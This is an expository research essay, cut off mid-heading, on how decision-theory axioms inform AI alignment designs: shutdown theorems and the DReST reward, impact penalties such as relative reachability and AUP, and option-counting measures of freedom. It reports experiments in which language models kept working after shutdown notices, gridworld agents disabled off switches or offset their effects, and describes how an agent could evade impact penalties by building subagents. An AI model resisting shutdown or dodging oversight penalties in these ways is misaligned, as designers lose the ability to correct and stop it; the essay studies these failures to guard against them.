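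Some philosophers reply that it is irrational for a choice to depend on what one has turned down in the past. Thornley answers that for an artificial agent it matters only whether such a rule is possible, and sticking to a plan clearly is. After this sequence of offers, the agent behaves as if it preferred Paris to Rome, so one could say its preferences have become more complete. But with different offers the same agent could end up refusing Paris and keeping Rome, so the rule doesn't commit it to a single utility function.

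The case for transitivity is stronger than the case for completeness, provided that the agent cares about the things being traded. This difference matters because designers may want an AI system to violate completeness.

### What a machine-checked proof checked

Li presents a version of the theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The paper describes the result as a "rigorous foundation" for AI alignment. Each checked step almost certainly follows from the definitions, but Lean doesn't check whether the definitions mean what their author intended.

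The checked steps include several useful lemmas. For example, if an agent strictly prefers p to q, it strictly prefers p to any mixture that gives both p and q positive weight. Toward proving that a utility function exists, the Lean code explained in the paper constructs u and proves some of its basic properties. According to the appendix, the full proof would go on to show that every lottery is as good as a mixture of the best and worst outcomes weighted by its expected utility, a step the appendix gives in ordinary mathematics.

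The definition of continuity has a bigger problem. The usual axiom applies when the agent strictly prefers p to q and q to r. Li's version requires only that p is strictly better than r and that q is no better than p and no worse than r, so q may be the same lottery as p. Suppose an agent strictly prefers an apple to an orange, and let p and q both be the apple and r be the orange. Li's axiom then requires some mixture of apple and orange to be strictly better than the apple. But by the lemma above, which follows from independence, the apple is strictly better than every such mixture.

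Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can therefore satisfy Li's axioms. The theorem is still true of that agent, since giving every outcome a utility of 0 represents its preferences, but it isn't the theorem the paper describes. Li presents the altered continuity axiom as more precise than the classical one. The paper also says that preferences based on a utility function satisfy all the axioms, but its code proves this only for independence, and preferences based on any non-constant utility function violate this version of continuity.

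The definitions that Li offers for AI systems have similar problems:

| Definition | Stated purpose | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safety constraint | The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes | For every lottery that risks catastrophe, some lottery is at least as good. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so this is always true |
| Deference principle | The AI respects clear human preferences | If people consistently prefer a cure to a plague, the AI must consider the plague at least as good as the cure |
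| Dataset coverage | The data cover enough human preferences | The dataset contains at least one comparison |
| Fit to the data | The reward model agrees with people's choices | The preferred option scores at least as high, so a model that scores everything 0 passes |

The code swaps two lotteries, which reverses the deference principle. The appendix explains the principle in the intended direction, so a reader who checked only the explanation would miss the mistake.

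Li then assumes in Lean, without proof, that a reward model meeting the data conditions has complete and transitive preferences. This is true whether or not the data conditions hold, because the model compares lotteries by assigning each a number, and comparing numbers is always complete and transitive. The function meant to construct a utility from preferences is a placeholder that returns 0.

This meets the first half of the test for "misled". An AI can satisfy the safety constraint while seeking catastrophe, yet the paper says the constraint provides "provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes". But nothing in the paper suggests that any developer has relied on it.

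Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026) are more careful about this in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*. They put their unproved steps into the theorem statements as named assumptions, and they warn that a clean report from Lean about a proof's foundations doesn't mean that the theorem has no assumptions. They found that one of their own early definitions was too strong when it failed in a simple example. Trying to prove that an agent that prefers apples to oranges satisfies every axiom would have exposed the continuity problem in the 2025 paper in the same way.

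### How coherent language models' choices are

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models to choose between two outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving some lives, and fitted a utility to each outcome. Larger models gave more decisive and consistent answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the expected utility of their outcomes.

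This is decent evidence that a utility function can summarize the models' answers. It is weaker evidence that their preferences are complete, because the models had to pick one of two options. A model with a preferential gap would presumably pick sometimes one and sometimes the other, and the fitted utilities would be nearly equal, as if the model were almost indifferent. A better test would be to improve one option slightly, for instance by adding $100. An indifferent model should then favour the improved option, while a model with a gap might still give mixed answers.

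A good fit also doesn't show that a model pursues what it ranks highly. A model could learn a consistent set of opinions from human writing and repeat them when asked, without those opinions affecting how it fixes a program or handles a customer. To show that the fitted utilities are goals, one would need to use them to predict what the model does in tasks where nobody asks for its preferences, especially when acting on those preferences requires giving something up. As in Aumann's example of the husband, the numbers can describe a set of choices well without being what their name suggests.

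### Why shutdown is hard for agents with complete preferences

Axioms are more useful to designers when they show which assumption causes a problem. Thornley's 2024 theorems about shutdown use them this way. The aim is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates the basic setup. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent its pressing, or try to get it pressed. These actions change only the probability of shutdown. Suppose the probabilities are 50%, 10% and 90%, and that the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4. Its expected utilities are then:

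- Leave: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7
- Prevent: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4
- Press: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

The agent prevents shutdown. If it valued staying on at less than 4, it would press the button itself, and it would have no reason to interfere only if the two values were equal. Thornley proves this without assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, that they meet some mild conditions on lotteries, and that the agent thinks at least one step ahead. It also assumes that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

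Thornley shows that a useful agent with complete preferences will probably lack a preference about shutdown less often than one might hope. For example, an agent might discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long run, and always prefer more facts between runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent has no preference between the two runs in a pair, completeness means that it is indifferent, and discovering one more fact in either run would break the tie. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so at most 6 of the 36 pairs are ties and the agent has a preference in at least 30.

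The agent may also give up something it values to get the outcome it prefers. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and that it places no value on an extra day in which it discovers nothing. It would then give up the 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101 tomorrow. Designers generally want agents to be this patient, since long projects require it, but patience also makes the agent willing to give up more to avoid shutdown.

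Thorstad objects that the basic theorem doesn't cover the case that matters most, in which a person has asked the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that valued staying on at 10 might now value it at much less than 4. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike tampering with the button after such a request, which violates one of the theorem's conditions. An agent could avoid the theorem's conclusion in either way, but only if it cares enough about people's interests or wishes, and a shutdown button is most useful when designers have failed to ensure that it does. Thorstad's stronger point is that the theorem alone doesn't show how often this failure would happen or how bad it would be.

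Experiments with current models have had mixed results. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which the three most capable of thirteen models kept working after a shutdown notice 88% to 95% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later got three leading models to comply every time by explaining to them how to shut themselves down.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Thornley, ran a larger test in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work, gave the agents a way to verify the sender, and ran 63,000 trials on seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of software tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with developers. In 12% to 26% of these failures, depending on the task set, the stated reason was that the task came first.

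Refusing to stop isn't always a fault, though. When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of verification, Claude Fable 5's non-compliance on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%. But Fable 5 stopped for only 1 of 32 fake requests hidden in files or query results, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. The trials measure only how a model responds once a request has arrived, whereas Thornley's theorems are mostly about what an agent would do beforehand to make the request less likely. A low rate of non-compliance doesn't show whether a model would do that.

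### Dropping completeness between runs of different lengths

According to the theorems, an agent that is safe to shut down must violate at least one of a list of conditions. Designers would not want to give up most of them. An agent that doesn't think one step ahead, for example, would be useless. Designers could try to train an aversion to tampering with the shutdown button, but the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering that came up in training. It could still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one.

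Thornley proposes dropping completeness, but only between runs of different lengths. The agent would have ordinary preferences between runs that end at the same time and no preference between runs that end at different times, however good or bad they are. It might always choose 5 facts over 4 in a short run, yet choose at random between 4 facts in a short run and 500 in a long one. This is a clear case of axioms constraining a design. The default was to maximize expected utility over all runs, and Thornley gave up completeness because it was part of what made that default dangerous.

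It sounds as though such an agent would resist shutdown at random. Thornley's answer is that a real agent rarely chooses between definite lengths, because whatever it does, the run might end early or late. With some further conditions, the agent then compares its options length by length and ignores how likely each length is. For example, suppose resisting shutdown raises the chance of a long run from 50% to 95%, but takes enough effort to cost one fact:

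| | Facts in a short run | Facts in a long run | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 5 | 12 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 12 = 8.5 |
| Resist shutdown | 4 | 11 | 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 11 = 10.65 |

An ordinary maximizer resists because 10.65 is more than 8.5. Thornley's agent allows shutdown because resisting gives it fewer facts whether the run is short or long. The argument depends on this loss of facts. Without it, the two rows would list the same numbers and the agent would have no reason to choose one over the other.

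To train such agents, Thornley and several co-authors developed a reward called DReST, which is smaller when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. In a simplified version, suppose an agent plays four games, each either short or long. Each game earns 1 point, multiplied by 0.9 for every earlier game of the same length. Four long games earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44 points, while two of each length earn 3.8. The agent can't observe or remember the lengths of its earlier games, so it can't deliberately alternate. Its best option is to choose at random each time, which earns 3.71 points on average.

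Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested DReST in 2026, in experiments that Thorstad describes. They trained deep reinforcement-learning agents in small grid worlds, where an agent moves around collecting coins and can step on a button to make the game last longer. They scored each agent on two measures:

- Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l), where Pr(l) is the probability that the game has length l. With two possible lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses them equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one.
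- Usefulness = Σ Pr(l) × (the coins the agent expects to collect at length l ÷ the most it could expect at that length).

Suppose the best short game yields one coin and the best long game yields two. Four possible agents would score as follows:

| Behaviour | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays the long game well | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Plays the long game 90% of the time, and plays both well | 0.47 | 1 | 1.9 |
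| Plays each length half the time, and plays both well | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Plays each length half the time, but collects only one coin in long games | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

The agents trained with DReST came close to the maximum on both measures, like the agent in the third row. This shows the reward can produce the intended random choice in small worlds. It doesn't directly show that the agents would refuse to accept a loss to avoid shutdown. That depends on the further conditions in Thornley's argument and would need its own test.

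Thorstad also objects that an agent can score perfectly on "Usefulness" while giving up much of what it could have earned. The agent in the third row gets a perfect score but collects fewer coins than the agent in the first. If the long game offered 100 coins instead of two, the third-row agent would average 50.5 and still have a Usefulness of 1. With two equally likely lengths, it always earns at least half of what it could have. With ten equally likely lengths, of which only the longest is worth anything, it would earn a tenth. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

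This matters more the more often an agent controls how long it runs. If people decide when a coding agent stops, the agent loses little by not caring how long it runs. Agents that can keep themselves running lose the most, and their resistance to shutdown would also be the most dangerous.

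## Penalties on an agent's impact

An agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent to anything its utility function leaves out, and designers always leave something out. Suppose a robot's reward depends only on how quickly it crosses a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot breaks the vase because going around it would take longer. Its designers can add a penalty for breaking vases, but that penalty won't protect a laptop or a cat in the next room.

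Researchers call such unwanted changes side effects. In the late 2010s, several of them looked for a general penalty on an agent's impact that would discourage side effects without anyone having to list them. They defended their formulas with desiderata and small experiments instead of characterization theorems, so their work shows how far designers can get without such theorems.

### Relative reachability

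Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward at each step of

r − β · d(s; s′).

Here r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is a baseline state, and d measures how far s deviates from s′. The weight β is a free parameter. A robot that makes omelettes has to break eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the small gain from a shortcut but not the large reward for an omelette.

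Their measure of deviation uses reachability, an idea that also appears in a later measure of human power. The reachability R(x; y) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y by its best route, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If γ is 1, reachability is just the probability of ever getting there. The relative reachability penalty is the average loss of reachability over the set S of all possible states:

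d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Suppose γ is 1, the robot can be in either of two rooms, and the vase can be whole or broken, which makes four states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all four. Once it has broken the vase, it can reach only the two with a broken vase. Compared with a baseline in which the vase is whole, the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

A simpler penalty would be 1 − R(s; s′), which measures only whether the agent can get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues reject it because it reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking more. Relative reachability does penalise each further vase, but by less each time. With two vases there are eight states. Breaking one vase puts four of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both puts six out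 of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. The penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − ½ᵏ, so the penalty for breaking a hundred is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. That could fix the problem, but it would also bring back the judgements about value that a general penalty is supposed to avoid.

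### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which may have nothing to do with the task. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, they define

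Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

and train the agent on

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where R is the task reward and λ, like β, is a weight that the designer picks. This method is called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. Relative reachability is roughly the special case in which each auxiliary goal is to reach one particular state and only losses count.

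For example, suppose the auxiliary goals are displaying the vase, delivering mail and dusting. In the table, each option is a single action and λ is 1.

| Option | Vase | Mail | Dusting | Penalty ÷ scale | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk around the vase | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1/30 = 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Walk through the vase | 0 | 10 | 8 | 12/30 = 0.40 | 1 | 0.60 |
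| Take the other robots' batteries and rush around | 14 | 14 | 14 | 12/30 = 0.40 | 1 | 0.60 |

The robot walks around the vase. If the designer had set λ to 0.2, the last three totals would be 0.89, 0.92 and 0.92, and the robot would break the vase or take the batteries.

Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for becoming more capable, as the robot does in the last row, to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. If the designers are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing will leave it unable to achieve any goal, so avoiding shutdown greatly increases what it can achieve. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to that increase.

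One of the auxiliary goals in the table involves the vase but, more surprisingly, the paper claims that random goals often work too. Damaging a factory's equipment makes it harder to produce almost anything, so an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also stay able to pursue the one its designers should have given it.

### What to compare the agent's effects with

Both penalties need a baseline. The obvious one is the state in which the agent started, but it also penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt before it reaches the customer.

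A second option is to compare the actual state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The agent then has no reason to interfere with the customer, but it may undo its own good work. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this offsetting. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that it isn't always bad. A robot that opens the front door to fetch groceries, for example, should close it again.

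The third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent incurs one penalty for moving the vase and has no reason to put it back. This baseline needs a correction for delayed effects, because a vase the agent has just put on a moving belt has not broken yet. The usual correction is to predict what would happen over several further steps of inaction, with and without the action.

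Doing nothing can also cause harm. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. An agent whose impact is measured against doing nothing then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "follow the road" as a better baseline for the car, but admit that such a default is hard to define for every task at once.

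### Turner's list of desiderata

In 2018, before these experiments with AUP, Alexander Turner published a list of sixteen properties that a penalty should have for designers to trust it with arbitrarily powerful agents. Some are precise enough to prove that a formula has them, or would be with a little more work, while others depend on what a reader finds reasonable.

| Desideratum | What it asks of the penalty | Proof or judgement |
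|---|---|---|
| Goal-agnostic | Works with any task reward and trades off smoothly against it | Proof, from the form of the formula |
| Value-agnostic | Needs no information about human values | Proof, by checking the formula's inputs |
| Representation-agnostic | Stays the same however the agent describes the world | Proof, once someone specifies the allowed descriptions |
| Environment-agnostic | Works in any computable environment | Proof that the formula is defined there; judgement that it works |
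| Natural kind | Rests on a universal, crisply defined idea that makes sense | Judgement |
| Apparently rational | Looks reasonable and needs no hacks | Judgement |
| Scope-sensitive | Grows in proportion to the size of the impact | Proof, given a separate measure of size |
| Irreversibility-sensitive | Grows in proportion to how irreversible the impact is | Proof, given a separate measure of irreversibility |
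| Corrigible | Never makes the agent less willing to accept correction | Proof for a specified off switch; judgement beyond that |
| Shutdown-safe | Covers plans that would do great damage if someone stopped the agent halfway | Proof, given a separate measure of damage |
| No offsetting | Gives the agent no reason to cancel out its own effects | Proof for cancelling them afterwards; judgement for arrangements made beforehand |
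| No clinginess or scapegoating | Gives the agent no reason to stop other people from acting or to have them cause the impact for it | Proof in a specified world; judgement in general |
| Knowably low-impact | Lets designers cap the impact before they switch the agent on | Proof of a cap on the penalty; judgement that the cap is low enough |
| Dynamically consistent | Leads the agent to judge a plan the same way before and during it | Proof |
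| Plausibly efficient | Has an approximation that someone could afford to compute | Judgement |
| Robust | Catches every action with a real impact, without anyone listing the ways to cheat | Judgement |

Turner then proposed the first version of AUP and ticked every item, counting anything from "probably true" to "provably true" as a tick. Turner ticked efficiency without yet knowing how to make the computation practical while keeping the other properties.

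This version used every computable utility function as an auxiliary goal, with more weight on simpler ones, and Turner proved several things about it. Later actions can't reduce the penalty an agent has already built up, because the penalty is a sum of absolute values. If an agent without the penalty prefers doing nothing to both avoiding shutdown and shutting itself down, the agent with the penalty does too. Any action that changes the agent's ability to achieve its own goal also changes its ability to achieve at least one other goal.

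Each of these theorems derives a property from the formula, but none proves the harder half of a characterization theorem, which is deriving the formula from the properties.

### The penalty that is always 1.01

Rewards in Turner's set-up lie between 0 and 1, so an agent never takes an action with a penalty above 1. Turner had used a penalty of 1.01 as a safety device to make the agent do nothing in certain situations. A commenter on the proposal soon pointed out that applying this penalty to every action except doing nothing would meet every desideratum on the list apart from "natural kind". This would prevent side effects by stopping the agent from ever doing anything.

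A constant penalty arguably fails two of the requirements, since it isn't proportional to the size or irreversibility of an impact. But a penalty of 1.01 plus a small amount proportional to the impact would meet both, and the agent still wouldn't move.

Turner replied that "natural kind" was on the list, and was thinking of adding another item. The commenter answered that 1.01 is arguably the more natural penalty, because it expresses the simple idea that anything other than inaction has an impact, whereas AUP strangely penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Naturalness is subjective, but a penalty that makes an agent useless is plainly bad.

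Only one of the sixteen items therefore ruled out a useless design, and it did so by appeal to taste. This came to light only because a reader thought of a counterexample. May's theorem doesn't depend on someone finding a counterexample, because its proof covers all 6,561 rules for three voters and shows that only majority rule meets the conditions. Without such a theorem, meeting every item on a list shows that a design has some good properties, but a terrible design might meet them all too.

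The obvious fix is to require that the agent can still do useful things. The commenter suspected that this would create a worse problem, because no penalty could be objective, prevent every catastrophe and leave the agent useful all at once. Nobody has proved this impossibility conjecture, and Turner thought it was far too early to believe it.

Naiff and Goel support the conjecture to some extent with an example from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. Suppose an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by how much matter ends up in a different place, killing everyone would be trivial by comparison. People care far more about the killing, but a penalty that reflects this has to include some information about what people care about.

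Turner later wrote that the list should no longer guide the field, although the commenter's three requirements seemed about right. Turner wanted to start from how designers work. They specify a goal, see what the agent does and correct the goal if necessary. This can go badly wrong if the agent makes what people want unattainable before they correct the goal, or prevents them from correcting it. The 2019 paper argues for AUP in these terms and does not use the list.

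### Tests in small worlds

For each bad incentive, Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld, a tiny simulated world of squares, in which an agent with that incentive would visibly misbehave. They trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes per world and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scored the desired behaviour as 1 and the undesired behaviour as 0.

In the sushi world, relative reachability and AUP's measure both scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state. In the vase world, the discounted form of relative reachability scored 0 when the baseline was never having acted. In a third world, the agent could push a box aside or take a shorter route that pushed it irretrievably into a corner. The simpler unreachability penalty scored 0 there with every baseline. Relative reachability and AUP's measure did well in all three worlds with the stepwise baseline.

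An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so in two of the three worlds the main danger came from the penalty. The researchers chose β by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one with the best score, which accounted for side effects and was hidden from the agent. That is reasonable for comparing designs, but a designer who doesn't know what the side effects will be can't choose β this way.

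Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds in 2019. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner (Options), bumping into a person (Damage), disabling its off switch (Correction), putting a rescued vase back on a belt (Offset) and blocking a pallet on its way to someone (Interference). They used 30 random auxiliary goals and compared several versions of the penalty:

| Version | Worlds failed |
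|---|---|
| Full AUP | None |
| AUP compared with the starting state | Correction, Interference |
| AUP compared with never having acted | Offset |
| AUP that penalizes only losses | Correction |
| AUP that doesn't predict several steps ahead | Correction |
| Relative reachability, losses only, compared with never having acted | Correction, Offset |
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

As few as five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate world, which supports the idea that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together. But reaching the target square ended the episode, and with it every chance of achieving the auxiliary goals, so the agent earned 1 − λ for finishing and never finished when λ was above 1.

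These experiments come closest to the verdict "constrained". Relative reachability had used the never-acted baseline. After the experiment with the vase on the belt showed that this baseline rewards offsetting, both groups switched to the stepwise baseline. The requirement "no offsetting" could rule out a design already in use because someone had turned the requirement into a test environment where an agent either puts the vase back or doesn't.

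### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Gridworlds have a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent moves through the grid and earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells. The reward ignores other, fragile patterns made of green cells. The paper says both penalties need more research before anyone can use them in worlds this large.

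Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP there with a single auxiliary goal. They let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high. They compared the penalized agent with one trained by the same algorithm, PPO, on the task reward alone. They measured side effects by how much each agent disturbed the green cells.

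| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns in a calm world | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Create patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

It is impressive that an arbitrary goal helped so much without greatly reducing reward. But a much cruder penalty, for any difference from the starting state, did better on side effects in two of the three calm worlds and about as well in the third. This penalty yielded less reward than AUP, and it failed badly in the world with random changes, where its agent usually earned nothing.

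Turner and colleagues also tested the agents in the same worlds where the agents had trained, so the table is weak evidence of how they behave in unfamiliar ones. In separate runs with a new world for every episode, AUP still had fewer side effects than PPO. When the researchers raised the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious. At higher values it stopped moving, as it would have with a constant penalty of 1.01.

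Naiff and Goel describe the natural way to set the penalty's weight as starting very high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This works if some range of weights makes the agent both useful and safe, and if people can tell when they have left that range. Some harms take a long time to appear, and the agent may foresee them when its designers don't.

### Work since 2025

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) describes impact measures as still limited to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds. The main obstacle is that these measures require the agent to observe the state of the world, and an agent that browses the web or runs a company's software sees only a small part of it.

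*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses this by calculating an AUP-style penalty from the agent's beliefs about the state. It also replaces λ with a strict ordering of five objectives, so no amount of success on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. The penalty comes fourth and the task last. The paper proves a theorem about corrigibility, but the result depends largely on the first objective, which directly gives the agent +1 for waiting for a person's decision and −1 for going ahead or switching itself off.

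In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep a penalty weight but adjust it while the agent runs. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which could be weaker AI models, and penalize actions that the overseers score differently from a cautious default. After each action, the weight rises if something bad happened and falls slightly if nothing did. If the target is one violation in twenty actions, for example, one violation raises the weight by as much as nineteen safe actions lower it.

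The method provably keeps the long-run rate of violations within the target, and in tests on software tasks and text games the rate came close to the target. The guarantee assumes that the default action is safe and that someone can recognise a violation when it happens. It also limits only the average rate, so it does not rule out a disastrous first violation.

Developers of language-model agents mostly handle side effects by means other than impact penalties. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes tests that replace real tools with simulated ones, systems that block hard-to-reverse actions, and labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. These approaches don't require a general definition of impact, but someone has to decide in advance which tools are destructive, and the labels are only advisory.

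### Power that the penalty doesn't count

Relative reachability and AUP both measure what the agent itself could do next. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) objects that this can miss power outside the agent. If an agent makes something it doesn't control, such as another AI system, the new system's power needn't count towards the agent's own ability, so the penalty can stay low while much more power is used to pursue the agent's goal. An agent can also lower its measured ability by restricting its own future actions. Armstrong argues that this turns a limit on what the agent is able to do into a much weaker limit on what it actually does.

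Penalties on lost ability are harder to evade by giving power to another system than penalties on gained ability are. If an agent gives power to a system it can't control, it becomes less able to achieve things itself and incurs the penalty. If it keeps control of that system, the system's power counts as its own, so it has lost nothing and the penalty still measures what it should. A penalty on gained ability misses power given to a system the agent doesn't control, because that power never counts as a gain.

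Armstrong compares three measures. One, called twenty billion questions, penalizes changes in a very long list of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or a stock exchange's closing price. It doesn't refer to the agent's abilities.

| Measure | What it penalizes | Could the agent make such a system? | Would that neutralize the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes in listed facts, whoever causes them | Yes | No |
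| Relative reachability | Losses in the agent's ability to reach states | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility | Gains and losses in the agent's ability to achieve goals | Probably | Mostly |

The result is worst for AUP because limiting the agent's power was a large part of its purpose. But the "No" for relative reachability doesn't mean the penalty is safe. Naiff and Goel point out that a sufficiently powerful agent can do great damage and can still reach almost any state, so failing to limit power eventually weakens this penalty too.

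Armstrong's objection meets the first half of the test for "misled". An agent could have a low measured impact but a large actual one, much as the husband in Aumann's example made choices that satisfied every axiom while the probability inferred from them was wrong. The objection doesn't meet the second half, because Turner had said from the start that AUP wasn't yet safe enough for highly capable agents.

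### Turner's reply

Turner responded in 2020 by replacing the auxiliary goals in the penalty with the agent's own task reward. Agents usually seek power to do better at their own goals. An agent might find a way to become much better at its task without becoming measurably better at a separate auxiliary goal, but this can't happen when the two goals are the same.

Turner also stopped penalizing losses and the reward an action brings immediately. The revised penalty is

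λ · max(Vₐ − V∅, 0) / (V − Q∅).

Vₐ is the most task reward the agent could expect to earn after action a, and V∅ is the same quantity after doing nothing for a step. V is the value of acting as well as possible from now on, and Q∅ is the value of doing nothing now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Suppose V is 16 and both Q∅ and V∅ are 11. An action with a Vₐ of 13 then has a penalty of λ × (13 − 11)/(16 − 11) = 0.4λ. In the Correction gridworld, the version of AUP that doesn't predict several steps ahead disabled the off switch at every λ up to 1. With the revised penalty, the agent disabled it only when λ was 0.125 or lower.

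The reply gives a good answer about which goal the penalty should use, but Armstrong's objection is about whose ability the penalty measures. Vₐ still depends on what the agent could do, so the agent can still lower it by restricting its own future actions. Armstrong made this point in response, and Turner broadly agreed. Turner expected a further design change to solve the problem, because earlier problems with AUP had been fixable. That is some reason for optimism, but several rounds of fixes had already failed to solve this problem, and Turner accepted this as evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder.

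The revision also removes some of the protection the penalty was meant to provide. The original AUP discouraged the robot from breaking the vase because that made other goals harder. The revised version measures only the robot's ability to do its own task, which breaking the vase doesn't improve. It might still stop the robot from taking the other robots' batteries, but it would let the robot break the vase.

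## Counting options as a measure of freedom

Impact penalties are meant to stop an AI system from doing harm. A more ambitious idea is to reward the system for increasing what people are able to do, which it could do without knowing what they want. This requires a measure of how free a person is. The simplest candidate is the number of options the person has, and economists have proved a characterization theorem for it. The paper that introduced the theorem, however, does not present it as a reason to count options.

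### Three axioms that force counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, rank menus, which are non-empty sets of options from a finite list. They assume that the ranking is transitive, but not that every two menus are comparable. Their three axioms are:

- No choice: all menus with a single option offer equal freedom.
- Two beat one: a menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
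- Independence: one menu offers at least as much freedom as another exactly when it still does after the same new option joins both.

Suppose the options are ways to travel. The proof then takes three steps.

1. Swapping one option for another changes nothing. {train} and {bus} are equal because neither offers a choice. By independence, {train, bike} equals {bus, bike}, and {train, bike, boat} equals {bus, bike, boat}. A series of such swaps can turn any menu into any other menu of the same size, so by transitivity all menus of the same size are equal.
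2. An extra option always adds freedom. {train, bus} beats {train}. By independence, {train, bus, bike} beats {train, bike}, and the same holds however many other options the two menus share.
3. A larger menu beats a smaller one. Remove options from the larger menu until the two are the same size. The original menu beats what remains, by step 2, and what remains equals the smaller menu, by step 1.

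The number of options therefore settles every comparison. Counting clearly satisfies all three axioms, so it is the only ranking that does.

*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) examines weaker versions of the axioms. If two options need only be at least as good as one, the only new possibility is that all menus tie. If independence also applies only when options are added, and not when they are removed, the ranking may instead count options up to some cap. With a cap of five, for example, a sixth option adds nothing. All of these rankings still ignore what the options are, which Foster attributes mainly to the no-choice axiom.

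### Trains, cars and colours

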